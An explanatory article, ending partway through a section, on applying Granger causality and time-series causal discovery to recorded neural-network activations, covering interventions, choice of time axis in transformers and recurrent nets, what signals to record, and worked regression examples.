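# Inferring directed influence between the parts of a neural network from recorded activations: Granger causality and time-series causal discovery in interpretability

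## What it means for one part of a network to influence another

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of small calculations, and researchers can record each result. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses these records, along with the network's internal settings, to work out how the network arrives at its output. This includes finding out which parts of the network act on which others. One approach, borrowed from time-series statistics, is to record many parts over a run and test whether the earlier activity of one helps predict the later activity of another. The best-known such test is Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger published in 1969 and which neuroscientists apply to brain recordings.

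Predicting a part of a network is different from influencing it, which is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### The parts of a network

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) illustrates the subject with a small feedforward network, in which numbers travel only from input to output. The input determines the activity of a first hidden layer, which determines that of a second, which determines the output. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

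Suppose a network has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and its input is a single positive number $x$. In the first layer, $p = 2x$ and $q = 3x$. In the second, $r = 2q$ and $s = p$. The output is $y = r + s$. The usual activation function replaces negative sums with zero, which changes nothing here because every sum is positive. With $x = 1$, the network computes $p = 2$, $q = 3$, $r = 6$, $s = 2$ and $y = 8$.

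These numbers are activations. An activation is the number or vector that a part of the network outputs at one step of a run. A unit is any part that an analysis treats as a single node. The natural units here are neurons, but a researcher could also treat the whole first layer as one unit whose activation is the pair $(p, q)$.

Most language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step for layer $l$ at position $t$ as

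$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l,$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of an attention layer and $m$ the output of an MLP, a small feedforward network much like the one above. The MLP works on one position at a time. The attention layer draws on the current position and all earlier ones. It contains several attention heads side by side, and each head has its own weights for selecting earlier positions and for what it carries over from them.

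This design settles some questions of influence before any activations are recorded. Within one pass through the text, an activation at a later position cannot affect one at an earlier position, and anything that passes between positions must go through at least one attention head. But each layer adds its output to a running sum that all later layers receive, so almost every part of a transformer is connected to almost every part downstream. Most of the interesting questions are about which of those connections matter on a given kind of text.

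Any claim that one unit of a network influences another depends on a choice of what the units are. Neurons and heads come with the architecture, but they may not line up with the concepts the network computes with, so many researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, from recorded activations, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction, called a sparse feature, is active on few inputs and often has a meaning a person can recognize, such as mentions of a certain city. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a change of basis and warns that a readable set of features may not be the only one that fits. Neurons may also be no worse a choice than learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron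 Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give an equally sparse description. McGrath and colleagues, faced with the same uncertainty about units, worked with whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse.

### Influence as the result of a change

A structural causal model is a list of variables together with a rule for computing each one from its parents, the variables that directly determine it. Variables with no parents in the list get their values from outside, according to some probability distribution. The small network is already a structural causal model, in which $x$ comes from outside, the parent of $r$ is $q$, and the parents of $y$ are $r$ and $s$. McGrath and colleagues state the general point in a heading, "the compute graph is the causal graph". The causal model here describes the network's own computation, and they make no claim about whether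 networks learn causal models of the world.

An intervention sets a unit's activation from outside instead of letting the network compute it. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do($p = 0$) means replacing the rule $p = 2x$ with $p = 0$, leaving every other rule unchanged, and running the network again. The results for $x = 1$ are below.

| Run | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | $s$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
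| No intervention | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| $p$ set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| $q$ set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Directed influence is the change in one unit that results from setting another unit to a different value. By this definition, $p$ influences $s$ and $y$ but not $r$, while $q$ influences $r$ and $y$ but not $s$. The influence is directed because the definition treats the two units differently. For example, setting $r$ to zero would not change $q$, even though $q$ influences $r$.

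McGrath and colleagues define the total effect on $Y$ of moving a variable $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$, for an input $u$, as

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z = z)).$$

When $p$ changes from 2 to 0, its total effect on $y$ is $6 - 8 = -2$. The direct effect is the change in $y$ when the researcher also holds every unit except $p$ and $y$ at its value from the untouched run. Here it is zero, because $p$ reaches $y$ only through $s$. An arrow from $p$ to $y$ is therefore correct in a diagram of total effects but not in one of direct effects.

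One part of a network can also have a direct effect on another without changing its value overall. In a toy model from McGrath and colleagues, $y$ is the sum of $x$ and a second term that always equals $-x$. Changing $x$ directly affects $y$, but the second term cancels every change, so $y$ stays at zero. They found that some late MLP layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model behave somewhat like this.

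Influence also depends on the input and on the change being made. A neuron that outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative will still output zero after a small change that leaves the sum negative, but it may respond strongly to a larger one. Asiaee therefore asks researchers to state the distributions of inputs and interventions that a claim covers. An experiment that swaps each internal coordinate with probability 0.1 tests a different claim from one that swaps each with probability 0.5.

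### Why a perfect prediction can be wrong about influence

Suppose a researcher runs the small network on a thousand different values of $x$ and records every activation without intervening. Such recordings are called observational data. In every run, $r$ is exactly three times $p$, so the two are perfectly correlated and $p$ predicts $r$ without error. The network also computes $p$ before $r$. Yet the table shows that setting $p$ to zero does not change $r$. The input $x$ is a common driver, meaning that it affects both $p$ and $r$ and so makes one predict the other.

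Joshi and colleagues distinguish whether A correlates with B from whether changing A changes B, two questions that are easy to confuse when working from recorded activations. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal accurately, that layer may be producing the refusal. It is equally possible that an earlier layer encodes something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. An intervention can show which explanation is correct, but more recordings of the same kind cannot.

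How well one part of a network predicts another also depends on the data, not just on the network. Suppose the small network has two inputs, $x_1$ feeding $p$ and $x_2$ feeding $q$. If the inputs always rise and fall together in the dataset, $p$ predicts $r$ perfectly, but if they vary independently, $p$ is useless for predicting $r$. The weights are the same in both cases, and so is the effect on $r$ of setting $p$.

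*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an extreme example of the gap between observation and mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The interpretability version uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier could predict this from its layers with better than trivial accuracy. A standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. The classifier's success is more instructive, because even random weights preserve some information about the input words, which an observer can decode although the network has no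 mechanism that uses it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words, where claims about the reasoning often rest on what an observer can decode.

Granger causality requires more than correlation. $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if $X$'s past improves the prediction of $Y$ beyond what $Y$'s own past and the past of any other recorded series already provide. Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013), in *Clive Granger*, trace the idea to his reading of a paper by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and stress that Granger put the "arrow of time" at the centre of the definition. The ideal definition required knowledge of all possible variables, which no researcher has, so Granger proposed a test on the variables that are available. Hendry and Teräsvirta note that adding a variable can reverse the test's result. In the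 small network, $p$ appears to cause $r$ when only those two are recorded. If $q$ is recorded too, $p$ no longer improves the prediction of $r$, because $q$ alone determines $r$.

### Recording brains, where changing them is hard

Such a test is most appealing where experiments are difficult. According to *Spontaneous Neural Dynamics and Multi-scale Network Organization*, researchers in many brain studies see only some of the interacting cells or regions and often cannot intervene. Critics have long complained that brain imaging is merely correlational, and *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* presents Granger-type methods as part of the field's response and as a proxy for causal inference.

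Neuroscientists distinguish functional connectivity, which is statistical dependence between the activity of two neural systems, from effective connectivity, which is the influence one system exerts over the other. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, class Granger causality as a directed form of functional connectivity. It is directed because it uses the order of events in time, but it detects dependence without specifying how that dependence arose. To study effective connectivity, they use dynamic causal modelling, in which the researcher writes equations for how hidden neural states drive one another and compares how well rival sets of equations account for the recordings. People who apply Granger causality to artificial networks sometimes drop this distinction and claim influence when they have only shown dependence.

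How much passive recording misses is partly an empirical question. In *Designing optimal perturbation inputs for system identification in neuroscience*, Ogino, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) simulated a small linear system with a steady 10 Hz oscillation and a 40 Hz oscillation that quickly died away. When they estimated the connections from an undisturbed recording, they got the ones behind the 40 Hz oscillation badly wrong, because it had faded from the data. A brief pulse revived it and improved the estimate. By contrast, *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* defines interventional connectivity as the effect of perturbing one node on all the other observed nodes, and reports that it could be predicted from recordings of the cortex at rest. Recordings can therefore carry information about influence, and the macaque researchers could check that theirs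 did because they also stimulated the cortex.

### Why anyone would infer what they could test

In an artificial network, there seems to be no reason to rely on recordings alone. McGrath and colleagues describe this setting as almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis, because the researcher knows the causal model down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. To find out whether $p$ influences $r$, one can inspect the weights, or set $p$ to zero and check whether $r$ changes. A reader may fairly wonder what a statistical test from econometrics could add.

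One reason to infer influence from recorded activations is the number of runs that interventions require. Setting a unit in one run shows its effect on everything downstream, but only for that unit, that value and that input. By a standard bound that Asiaee applies to such experiments, 738 runs are enough to estimate one average effect, on a score from 0 to 1, to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence. Repeating this for ten thousand units, one at a time, would take more than seven million runs. Asiaee also gives methods that need far fewer when the effect varies little from run to run. A single run with no intervention yields activations for all ten thousand units, and a researcher might hope to use them to decide which interventions to try.

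Another motive is that the influence between two units is not always a single weight. In the small network, the influence of $q$ on $r$ is a weight of 2, but no single weight gives the influence between two attention heads several layers apart, or between two sparse features. That influence passes through the residual stream and the layers in between, and its strength changes with the text. Knowing all the parameters is therefore not enough, in practice, to determine how much one unit influences another.

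The remaining motive applies when a model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. A unit in the last layer can then affect a unit in the first layer one token later through the chosen token, even though no connection runs backwards through the layers within a single pass. Friston and colleagues cite the prevalence of loops in the brain as a reason to use Granger causality there. In a language model, treating each token as a separate step turns the loop into a chain, and a researcher can still intervene at any link. But changing an activation may change a token, and from then on the model continues a different text, so the original and altered runs no longer match position by position.

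## Choosing the time axis and the signals to record

Granger's definition relates one unit's past to another unit's future, so a test needs an ordering to serve as time. Brain recordings are already ordered in time, but a transformer's activations form a table with an entry for every unit at every layer and token position, so the researcher has to choose which direction through the table counts as forward. The chosen ordering is the time axis. A unit's activation trace is the sequence of its activations along this axis, and the lag of an arrow is the number of steps between the supposed cause and its effect.

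An arrow that means "X one step earlier predicts Y" stands for a different physical route on each axis.

| Time axis | Length of a trace | Same weights at every step? | Possible route of a lagged influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent steps | Length of the input | Yes | Recurrent weights |
| Token positions, fixed text | Length of the text | Yes | Attention, into a higher layer |
| Token positions, generated text | Length of the output | Yes | Attention, or the chosen tokens |
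| Layer depth | Number of layers | Usually not | The residual stream |
| Rounds of a task | Number of rounds | Yes | The text of earlier answers |

The weights matter because most methods for inferring directed links from time series assume that a link present at one step is present at every step. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023) states this assumption explicitly and calls it stationarity.

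### Recurrent steps

A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version,

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the input, $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights, and $f$ is the activation function. If the entry of $W$ that leads from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is not zero, unit $i$ acts directly on unit $j$ one step later. An arrow at lag 1 can therefore stand for a single weight, and a researcher can look that weight up. An arrow at lag 2 cannot, because nothing in the equation reaches back two steps. It has to stand for a path with an intermediate stop.

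Granger-type tests fit this axis best because the steps follow the order of computation and the same $W$ applies throughout. A weight's effect still varies between steps, since a unit whose summed input stays negative may not respond at all. The input also reaches many units at once and can act as a common driver, so it belongs among the recorded series.

### The arrows a transformer permits

A transformer passes no hidden state along a layer from one position to the next. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, an attention head in layer $l$ at position $t$ reads the residual stream that layer $l-1$ left at positions 1 to $t$. The MLP of layer $l$ then reads position $t$ alone. The residual stream after the layer is therefore some function

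$$z_t^l = F_l(z_1^{l-1}, z_2^{l-1}, \ldots, z_t^{l-1}).$$

Nothing on the right-hand side belongs to layer $l$, so changing the residual stream after layer $l$ at position 1 cannot alter it after the same layer at position 2, even though position 2 comes later in the text. Applying the rule layer by layer shows that, within one pass, a change at layer $k$ and position $s$ can reach layer $l$ and position $t$ only if $l > k$ and $t \geq s$.

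When the units are heads and neurons, influence can also occur within a layer at the same position. A head writes its output before the layer's MLP reads the stream, so it can influence the MLP's neurons. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot influence one another at that position.

In a transformer with two layers and three positions, let $A_t$ be the residual stream after layer 1 at position $t$, and $B_t$ the stream after layer 2 at the same position. Which activations can influence which others depends on where the text comes from. In a fixed-text run, the model processes a given text, and its outputs do not affect its later inputs. In a generation run, the tokens it produces become its later inputs. The table covers both kinds of run and assumes that the model generates the tokens at positions 2 and 3 in the generation run. "Yes" means that the row can influence the column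 in both kinds of run, "tokens" means that it can do so only in a generation run, and "no" means that it cannot in either.

| From / to | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | – | tokens | tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| $A_2$ | no | – | tokens | no | yes | yes |
| $A_3$ | no | no | – | no | no | yes |
| $B_1$ | no | tokens | tokens | – | tokens | tokens |
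| $B_2$ | no | no | tokens | no | – | tokens |
| $B_3$ | no | no | no | no | no | – |

A fixed-text run permits arrows for six of the 30 ordered pairs. Of the 24 forbidden arrows, 12 stay within a layer, nine run from layer 2 down to layer 1, and three run from layer 1 to an earlier position in layer 2. Any forbidden arrow in a test's results must be an error, so these arrows can be used to check the test.

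A small numerical example illustrates the rule. Suppose each token is a number, and each layer adds to every position the average of the previous layer's values up to and including that position. A real head weights positions unequally, according to their content. For the tokens 2, 4 and 6, layer 1 gives $A = (4, 7, 10)$ and layer 2 gives $B = (8, 12.5, 17)$. If we set $A_1$ to 1, $A_2$ and $A_3$ stay at 7 and 10, because the network computes them from the tokens, but $B$ becomes $(2, 11, 16)$.

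### Token positions in a fixed text

In a fixed-text run, a lagged arrow can reflect a real influence only if it leads from a lower layer to a higher one. An arrow at lag 5 means that one or more attention heads carried information forward a total of five positions. But a head's attention depends on content rather than distance. A head that links a verb to its subject may attend two tokens back in one sentence and nine in the next, so a test for an effect at one fixed lag will detect only some of these cases.

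When token position is the time axis, much of the influence within the network has no lag. If a neuron in layer 3 affects a neuron in layer 10 at the same token, both activations have the same time stamp, and a test that uses only past values misses the influence. Some causal discovery methods allow these simultaneous links, known as contemporaneous links. In a transformer, the researcher can at least determine their direction without statistics, because the lower layer is always computed first.

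Arrows within a layer are the most likely to mislead. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the activations of a single layer with two kinds of link between features, one from earlier tokens and one within the same token. On a fixed text, neither kind of link can represent one feature influencing another inside the network, though both may still describe well how concepts follow one another in writing.

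Prediction within a layer is still easy to find. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on one layer each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They found that a feature's activation some tokens earlier helped to reconstruct the layer's current activation vector, and that the gain shrank as the lag grew. The gain disappeared when they took the earlier activations from shuffled documents, built from sentences of unrelated texts. In connected prose, then, a layer's past activations contain information about its later ones, even though they don't directly affect later activations in the same layer. Both depend on the same earlier words and subject matter, which are common drivers.

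### Token positions in a generation run

When a model writes its own text, there is a second channel between positions, which Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) call token feedback in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. The top layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token, the model picks one, and that token enters the bottom layer at the next position. This is the only path from higher layers to lower ones, and it carries very little information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits.

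A feature can therefore influence the same layer at a later token, but only by changing what the model writes. Suppose the toy transformer writes a 4 at position 2 whenever $B_1$ is above 5, and a 2 otherwise. Setting $A_1$ to 1 lowers $B_1$ to 2, so the model writes a 2 and $A_2$ falls from 7 to 4. Setting $A_1$ to 3 lowers $B_1$ only to 6, so the model still writes a 4 and $A_2$ does not change. Many models instead draw the next token at random according to its probability. Even a small change then shifts the probabilities, and its influence appears as a difference between averages over many runs.

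Replaying the text separates the two channels. If a researcher feeds the finished text back to the model as fixed input, the activations are the same as before, apart from rounding, but an intervention can no longer change a token. Any effect that remains must have travelled through attention. Fifteen of the arrows in the table are possible during generation and only six during replay, but because the recordings are the same, no statistical test on the activations can determine which set applies. The researcher has to know how the text was produced and whether the claim is about the model reading it or writing it.

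All this holds for standard transformers, but some newer designs are exceptions. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses several, including COCONUT, which feeds the final hidden state back in as the next input, and the *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), which passes a hidden state along with each token. Tirosh and colleagues' design, LIFT, feeds back a truncated list of next-token probabilities. On a task that requires tracking a sequence of twelve permutations, two-layer LIFT models solved every case, while an ordinary two-layer transformer performed at chance. In such models, many of the "tokens" entries in the table no longer depend on which token the model picks.

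Recurrent blocks are another exception. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out that a recurrent block can pass information from earlier tokens to later ones within the same layer. In a network that uses such blocks in place of attention, a lagged arrow within a layer may therefore represent direct influence.

### Layer depth

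Depth is the time axis along which influences within a single token position have a lag. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the residual stream at the last token of a text through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream twice per layer, before the attention step and before the MLP, and treated each of its 4,096 coordinates as a unit with a 64-step time series. Across a thousand texts, a coordinate's values at successive steps had correlations above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) also approximates the steps between layers with a linear map. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that transformers, unlike recurrent networks, have no inherent dynamics in time. The direction of the axis is still sound, because lower layers act on higher ones.

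A coordinate of the residual stream has a past along the layer axis because every layer adds to the same vector. An attention head exists at only one layer and produces one output per position, so it lacks the past values that Granger's definition requires. Joining the outputs of "head 5" from each layer into a series does not help, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping the labels of two heads in a layer would change the series without changing the network.

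Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, an entry in an online collection of methods for checking interpretability claims, proposes using layer order as the time axis. Its general definition of transfer entropy accounts for the target's previous value, but its formula for transformer components drops that term. The formula instead measures how much information $X$ gives about $Y$ beyond what all the other components that could influence $Y$ provide. This is a sensible thing to measure in a network, but it is no longer Granger causality because it doesn't account for the target's own past. It detects only dependence between $X$ and $Y$, so the direction of influence has to be taken from the architecture.

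Using layers as the time axis also gives a short series. A network with 32 layers gives 32 steps, or 64 with two recordings per layer, and a longer text does not add any. A researcher can collect many texts, but each layer has its own weights, so a relationship between layers 3 and 4 may not hold between layers 20 and 21. Pooling the steps therefore violates the assumption of stationarity. Analysing each pair of layers separately allows for these differences, but it is an ordinary regression across texts rather than a time-series analysis.

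Looped transformers reduce both problems by running the same layers more than once. The machine-learning writer Raschka describes two such models, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. A head in these models has two or four values per position, which is too few for much of a time series. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can repeat a block as many times as the user wants. A head in that block could have a long trace with constant weights, much like a unit in a recurrent network.

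### Rounds of a repeated task

On the coarsest time axis, each step is a whole response. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same 30 questions in each of 50 rounds. When answering one question, the model saw only the other 29 answers from the previous round. Every influence between answers therefore had a lag of exactly one round, whereas attention could have reached back any number of rounds if the earlier ones had stayed in the context.

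An arrow on this axis represents influence that passes through the text and through a great deal of computation on either side of it. If a feature for guilt in one round influences a feature for depressed mood in the next, then the guilt feature changed what the model wrote, and reading those words changed the depressed-mood feature. This is directed influence by the definition used so far, and it can form cycles across rounds without contradicting the architecture. However, it reveals very little about which parts of the network are connected. Recording fifty time steps also requires 1,500 answers.

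### What to record from each unit

Most tests expect one number per unit per step, but much of a transformer's activity consists of vectors, and any method of reducing a vector to one number loses information.

A neuron is the easy case, because its activation is already a number. But a single neuron's trace omits the rest of the layer, which matters if the network spreads a concept over many neurons. A coordinate of the residual stream is also a single number, but there is less reason to treat it as a unit. Ferrando and colleagues explain why with a network that only multiplies by matrices. Rotating its internal vectors and undoing the rotation in the next matrix changes the coordinates but leaves the output exactly the same. A neuron's activation function acts on each number separately, which makes the neurons natural axes. An arrow between two residual-stream coordinates may reflect little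 more than the choice of axes.

Attention heads output vectors, and a common shortcut is to record only each vector's length, or norm. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) recorded the norm of every head's output over 100 generated tokens. The norm is a good measure of whether a head is doing anything. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models by zeroing the heads each method picked out and measuring the loss of accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam. The average output norm, taken relative to other heads in the layer, ranked first in eight models and in the top three in 13. On average, more than 12 per cent of heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within about one percentage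 point of the original. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains that a head can be inactive by attending to a token whose contribution is close to zero, so that the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

But the norm does not register what an active head writes. Suppose a head's output has two components and alternates between

$$u = (3, 4) \quad \text{and} \quad v = (-3, -4).$$

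Both have norm $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the recorded trace is 5, 5, 5, 5. A neuron that adds the two components and replaces negative sums with zero receives 7, −7, 7, −7 and outputs 7, 0, 7, 0. The head completely determines the neuron's output, but the head's trace is constant and cannot help predict anything. The norm can also change while the direction, which carries the content, stays the same. For example, the norm doubles if the output goes from $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$.

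Norms are also hard to compare across heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that in Llama-3.2-3B, a norm of 1.0 for the vectors a head reads from may be the largest in one layer and the smallest in another. They also measured head outputs before the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, and that matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. Recording the output's projection onto a chosen direction keeps the sign, and would give 5 and −5 for $u$ and $v$ along the direction of $u$. Recording the whole vector loses no information, but with 100 numbers per head, a linear prediction of one head from another needs 10,000 coefficients for a single lag.

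Sparse features keep the direction, since each feature is a direction, and they are easier to name, but they lose continuity over time. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each token separately, and *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that its training objective implicitly assumes that features are independent over time and that about the same number are needed at every token. Luo and colleagues found that after a feature fires, the layer's activation vector stays partly aligned with the feature's direction for some tokens. A trace from a standard autoencoder can therefore show a spike followed by zeros when the underlying signal fades slowly, and a causality test would then use inaccurate past values.

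Their remedy gives each feature a memory. With $a_t$ as the feature's fresh activation at token $t$, the recorded value is

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda) a_t,$$

where training chooses a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each feature. At $\lambda = 0.9$, about 35 per cent of a spike's initial effect is left after ten tokens. This suits their purpose, which is to monitor what a model retains over a long text. For a causal test it has a drawback, because the formula itself puts the feature's past into its present, and a test could mistake this memory for the network's. The fresh activations $a_t$ are the safer series to test.

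Averaging activations over a sentence, as Lee and colleagues did before extracting their features, loses the order of events within it. Suppose a lower-layer unit $X$ influences a higher-layer unit $Y$ one token later, and every sentence has 20 tokens. Of the 20 effects that start in a sentence, 19 reach $Y$ within the same sentence, so they look simultaneous in the averages. Only the last one reaches $Y$ in the next sentence and still appears as a lag.

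Worse, averages can make a one-way influence look mutual, a result that *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) traces to work by Tiao and Wei in 1976. The example shows how. Let $Y$ simply copy $X$'s previous value. Over a sentence, the average of $X$ minus the average of $Y$ is then

$$\bar{X} - \bar{Y} = \frac{X_{20} - X_0}{20},$$

where $X_0$ is the value just before the sentence began. The difference gives a clue to where $X$ ended up. If $X$ changes slowly, that is also a clue to where it starts the next sentence, and so $Y$'s average helps to predict $X$'s next average even when $X$'s own average is already known. A Granger test on the sentence averages would report an arrow from $Y$ to $X$, which the architecture forbids. Recording at every token avoids the problem, and a researcher who wants sentence averages can still compute them later.

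## Testing whether one unit's past predicts another

Once every unit has a trace of one number per step, a Granger test fits two regressions and compares their errors. Norbert Wiener proposed the underlying idea in 1956, but it lacked the methods needed for practical use, as Ding, Chen and Bressler note in *Granger Causality* (2006). Granger's *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969) supplied definitions that researchers could test on data.

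Granger later described the idea as having two components. A cause occurs before its effect, and it contains information about the effect that no other variable contains. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, put this in terms of probability distributions. $X$ does not Granger-cause $Y$ at time $t$ if

$$P(Y_t \mid Y^-, X^-, U^-) = P(Y_t \mid Y^-, U^-),$$

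where the minus sign means "all values before $t$" and $U$ is everything else the researcher knows. In other words, deleting $X$'s history makes no difference to what one should expect of $Y$.

### The two regressions

Comparing whole distributions is difficult, so the standard test compares linear predictions. The restricted regression predicts $Y$ from its own last $m$ values:

$$Y_t = a_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j Y_{t-j} + e_t.$$

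The full regression adds the last $m$ values of $X$:

$$Y_t = c_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j Y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j X_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The residuals $e_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are the parts of $Y_t$ that each regression fails to predict. Ding and colleagues measure the strength of the arrow by the log ratio of their variances,

$$G_{X \to Y} = \ln \frac{\mathrm{var}(e)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)},$$

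which is zero if $X$'s past adds nothing. On real data the estimate is almost never exactly zero. The full regression can always match the restricted one by setting every $b_j$ to zero, and it usually does slightly better by fitting chance patterns. The F-test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

$$F = \frac{(R_r - R_f)/m}{R_f/(n - 2m - 1)}.$$

Here $R_r$ and $R_f$ are the sums of squared residuals in the restricted and full regressions, and $n$ is the number of steps with a complete set of lags. $F$ averages about 1 if $X$ adds nothing.

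### A worked example

Suppose that

$$Y_t = 0.5\,Y_{t-1} + 0.4\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $X_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are independent random draws at every step, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One could think of $X$ and $Y$ as units in a recurrent network with a weight of 0.4 from $X$ to $Y$. A network reading a fixed text usually contains no randomness, so $\varepsilon$ stands for whatever else moves $Y$, such as the input and the units nobody recorded. If a researcher recorded all of it and the network were linear, the full regression would predict $Y$ perfectly and the log ratio would involve a division by zero.

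With one lag, the full regression accounts for both $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1}$, leaving only $\varepsilon_t$, which has variance 1. The restricted regression omits $X$, so its residual is $0.4X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, with variance $0.4^2 + 1 = 1.16$. Adding more lags of $Y$ would not reduce this variance, because $X$ is drawn independently at each step. The log ratio of the two variances is therefore $\ln 1.16 \approx 0.148$. With 500 steps, the expected $F$ is about $500 \times 0.16 = 80$, far above the 5 per cent threshold of about 3.9.

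To test the other direction, the researcher swaps the roles of $X$ and $Y$. Nothing in the past predicts $X$, so its residual variance is 1 with or without $Y$'s past in the regression.

| Direction | Restricted variance | Full variance | Log ratio | Expected $F$, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y$ | 1.16 | 1 | 0.148 | about 80 |
| $Y \to X$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | about 1 |

On average, $F$ for the second row will exceed the threshold by chance in one run out of 20. Testing many pairs of units therefore produces many false positives, and the researcher has to correct for the number of tests.

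Leaving out a unit's own past would make the test detect influence where there is none. Suppose $X$ has some memory, so that $X_t = 0.8X_{t-1} + \eta_t$, where $\eta$ is independent noise with variance 0.36 (which keeps the variance of $X$ at 1). $Y_{t-1}$ now has a correlation of about 0.32 with $X_t$, even though $Y$ never influences $X$, because $Y_{t-1}$ depends on $X_{t-2}$, which is correlated with $X_t$. Once the regression includes $X_{t-1}$, adding $Y_{t-1}$ does not improve the prediction, and the log ratio is again zero.

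$F$ also depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 in place of 0.4 would give an expected $F$ of about 11, which is highly significant, but would reduce the residual variance by only 0.01%. It is easy to collect that much data from a language model, so a significant result may reflect a very small effect. The log ratio is more useful to report because it does not grow with the length of the recording.

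### Accounting for other recorded units

If a third unit $Z$ was also recorded, both regressions include its past. The log ratio, now called conditional Granger causality, measures how much $X$'s past improves the prediction of $Y$ beyond using the pasts of $Y$ and $Z$ alone.

Ding and colleagues tested Granger causality on a simulated network of five units, using 500 runs of 10 steps each. Unit 1 influenced unit 2 after two steps and unit 3 after three. Testing one pair at a time falsely indicated that unit 2 influenced unit 3, because unit 2 received unit 1's signal one step before unit 3 did. It also indicated a direct influence from unit 1 to unit 5, though unit 1 reached unit 5 only through unit 4. Both errors disappeared when the test included the other three units, and the remaining connections matched the network's wiring.

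The group then applied the method to recordings from two macaques holding down a lever. In one animal, past activity in S1, a touch-related area, helped predict activity in area 7a. This effect was no longer significant once the test included area 7b. The result agreed with the anatomy, in which S1 projects to 7b, and 7b projects to 7a.

A conditional test controls only for the variables it includes, so an unrecorded common driver may still make one unit appear to influence another. But including every unit requires many coefficients. A joint model of 100 attention heads with five lags has $100^2 \times 5 = 50{,}000$ coefficients, or 500 for each head.

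### Preparing the traces

The example was easy because its coefficients were constant and one lag was known to be enough. A researcher working with activation traces has to establish both conditions, and it helps to do so in a fixed order.

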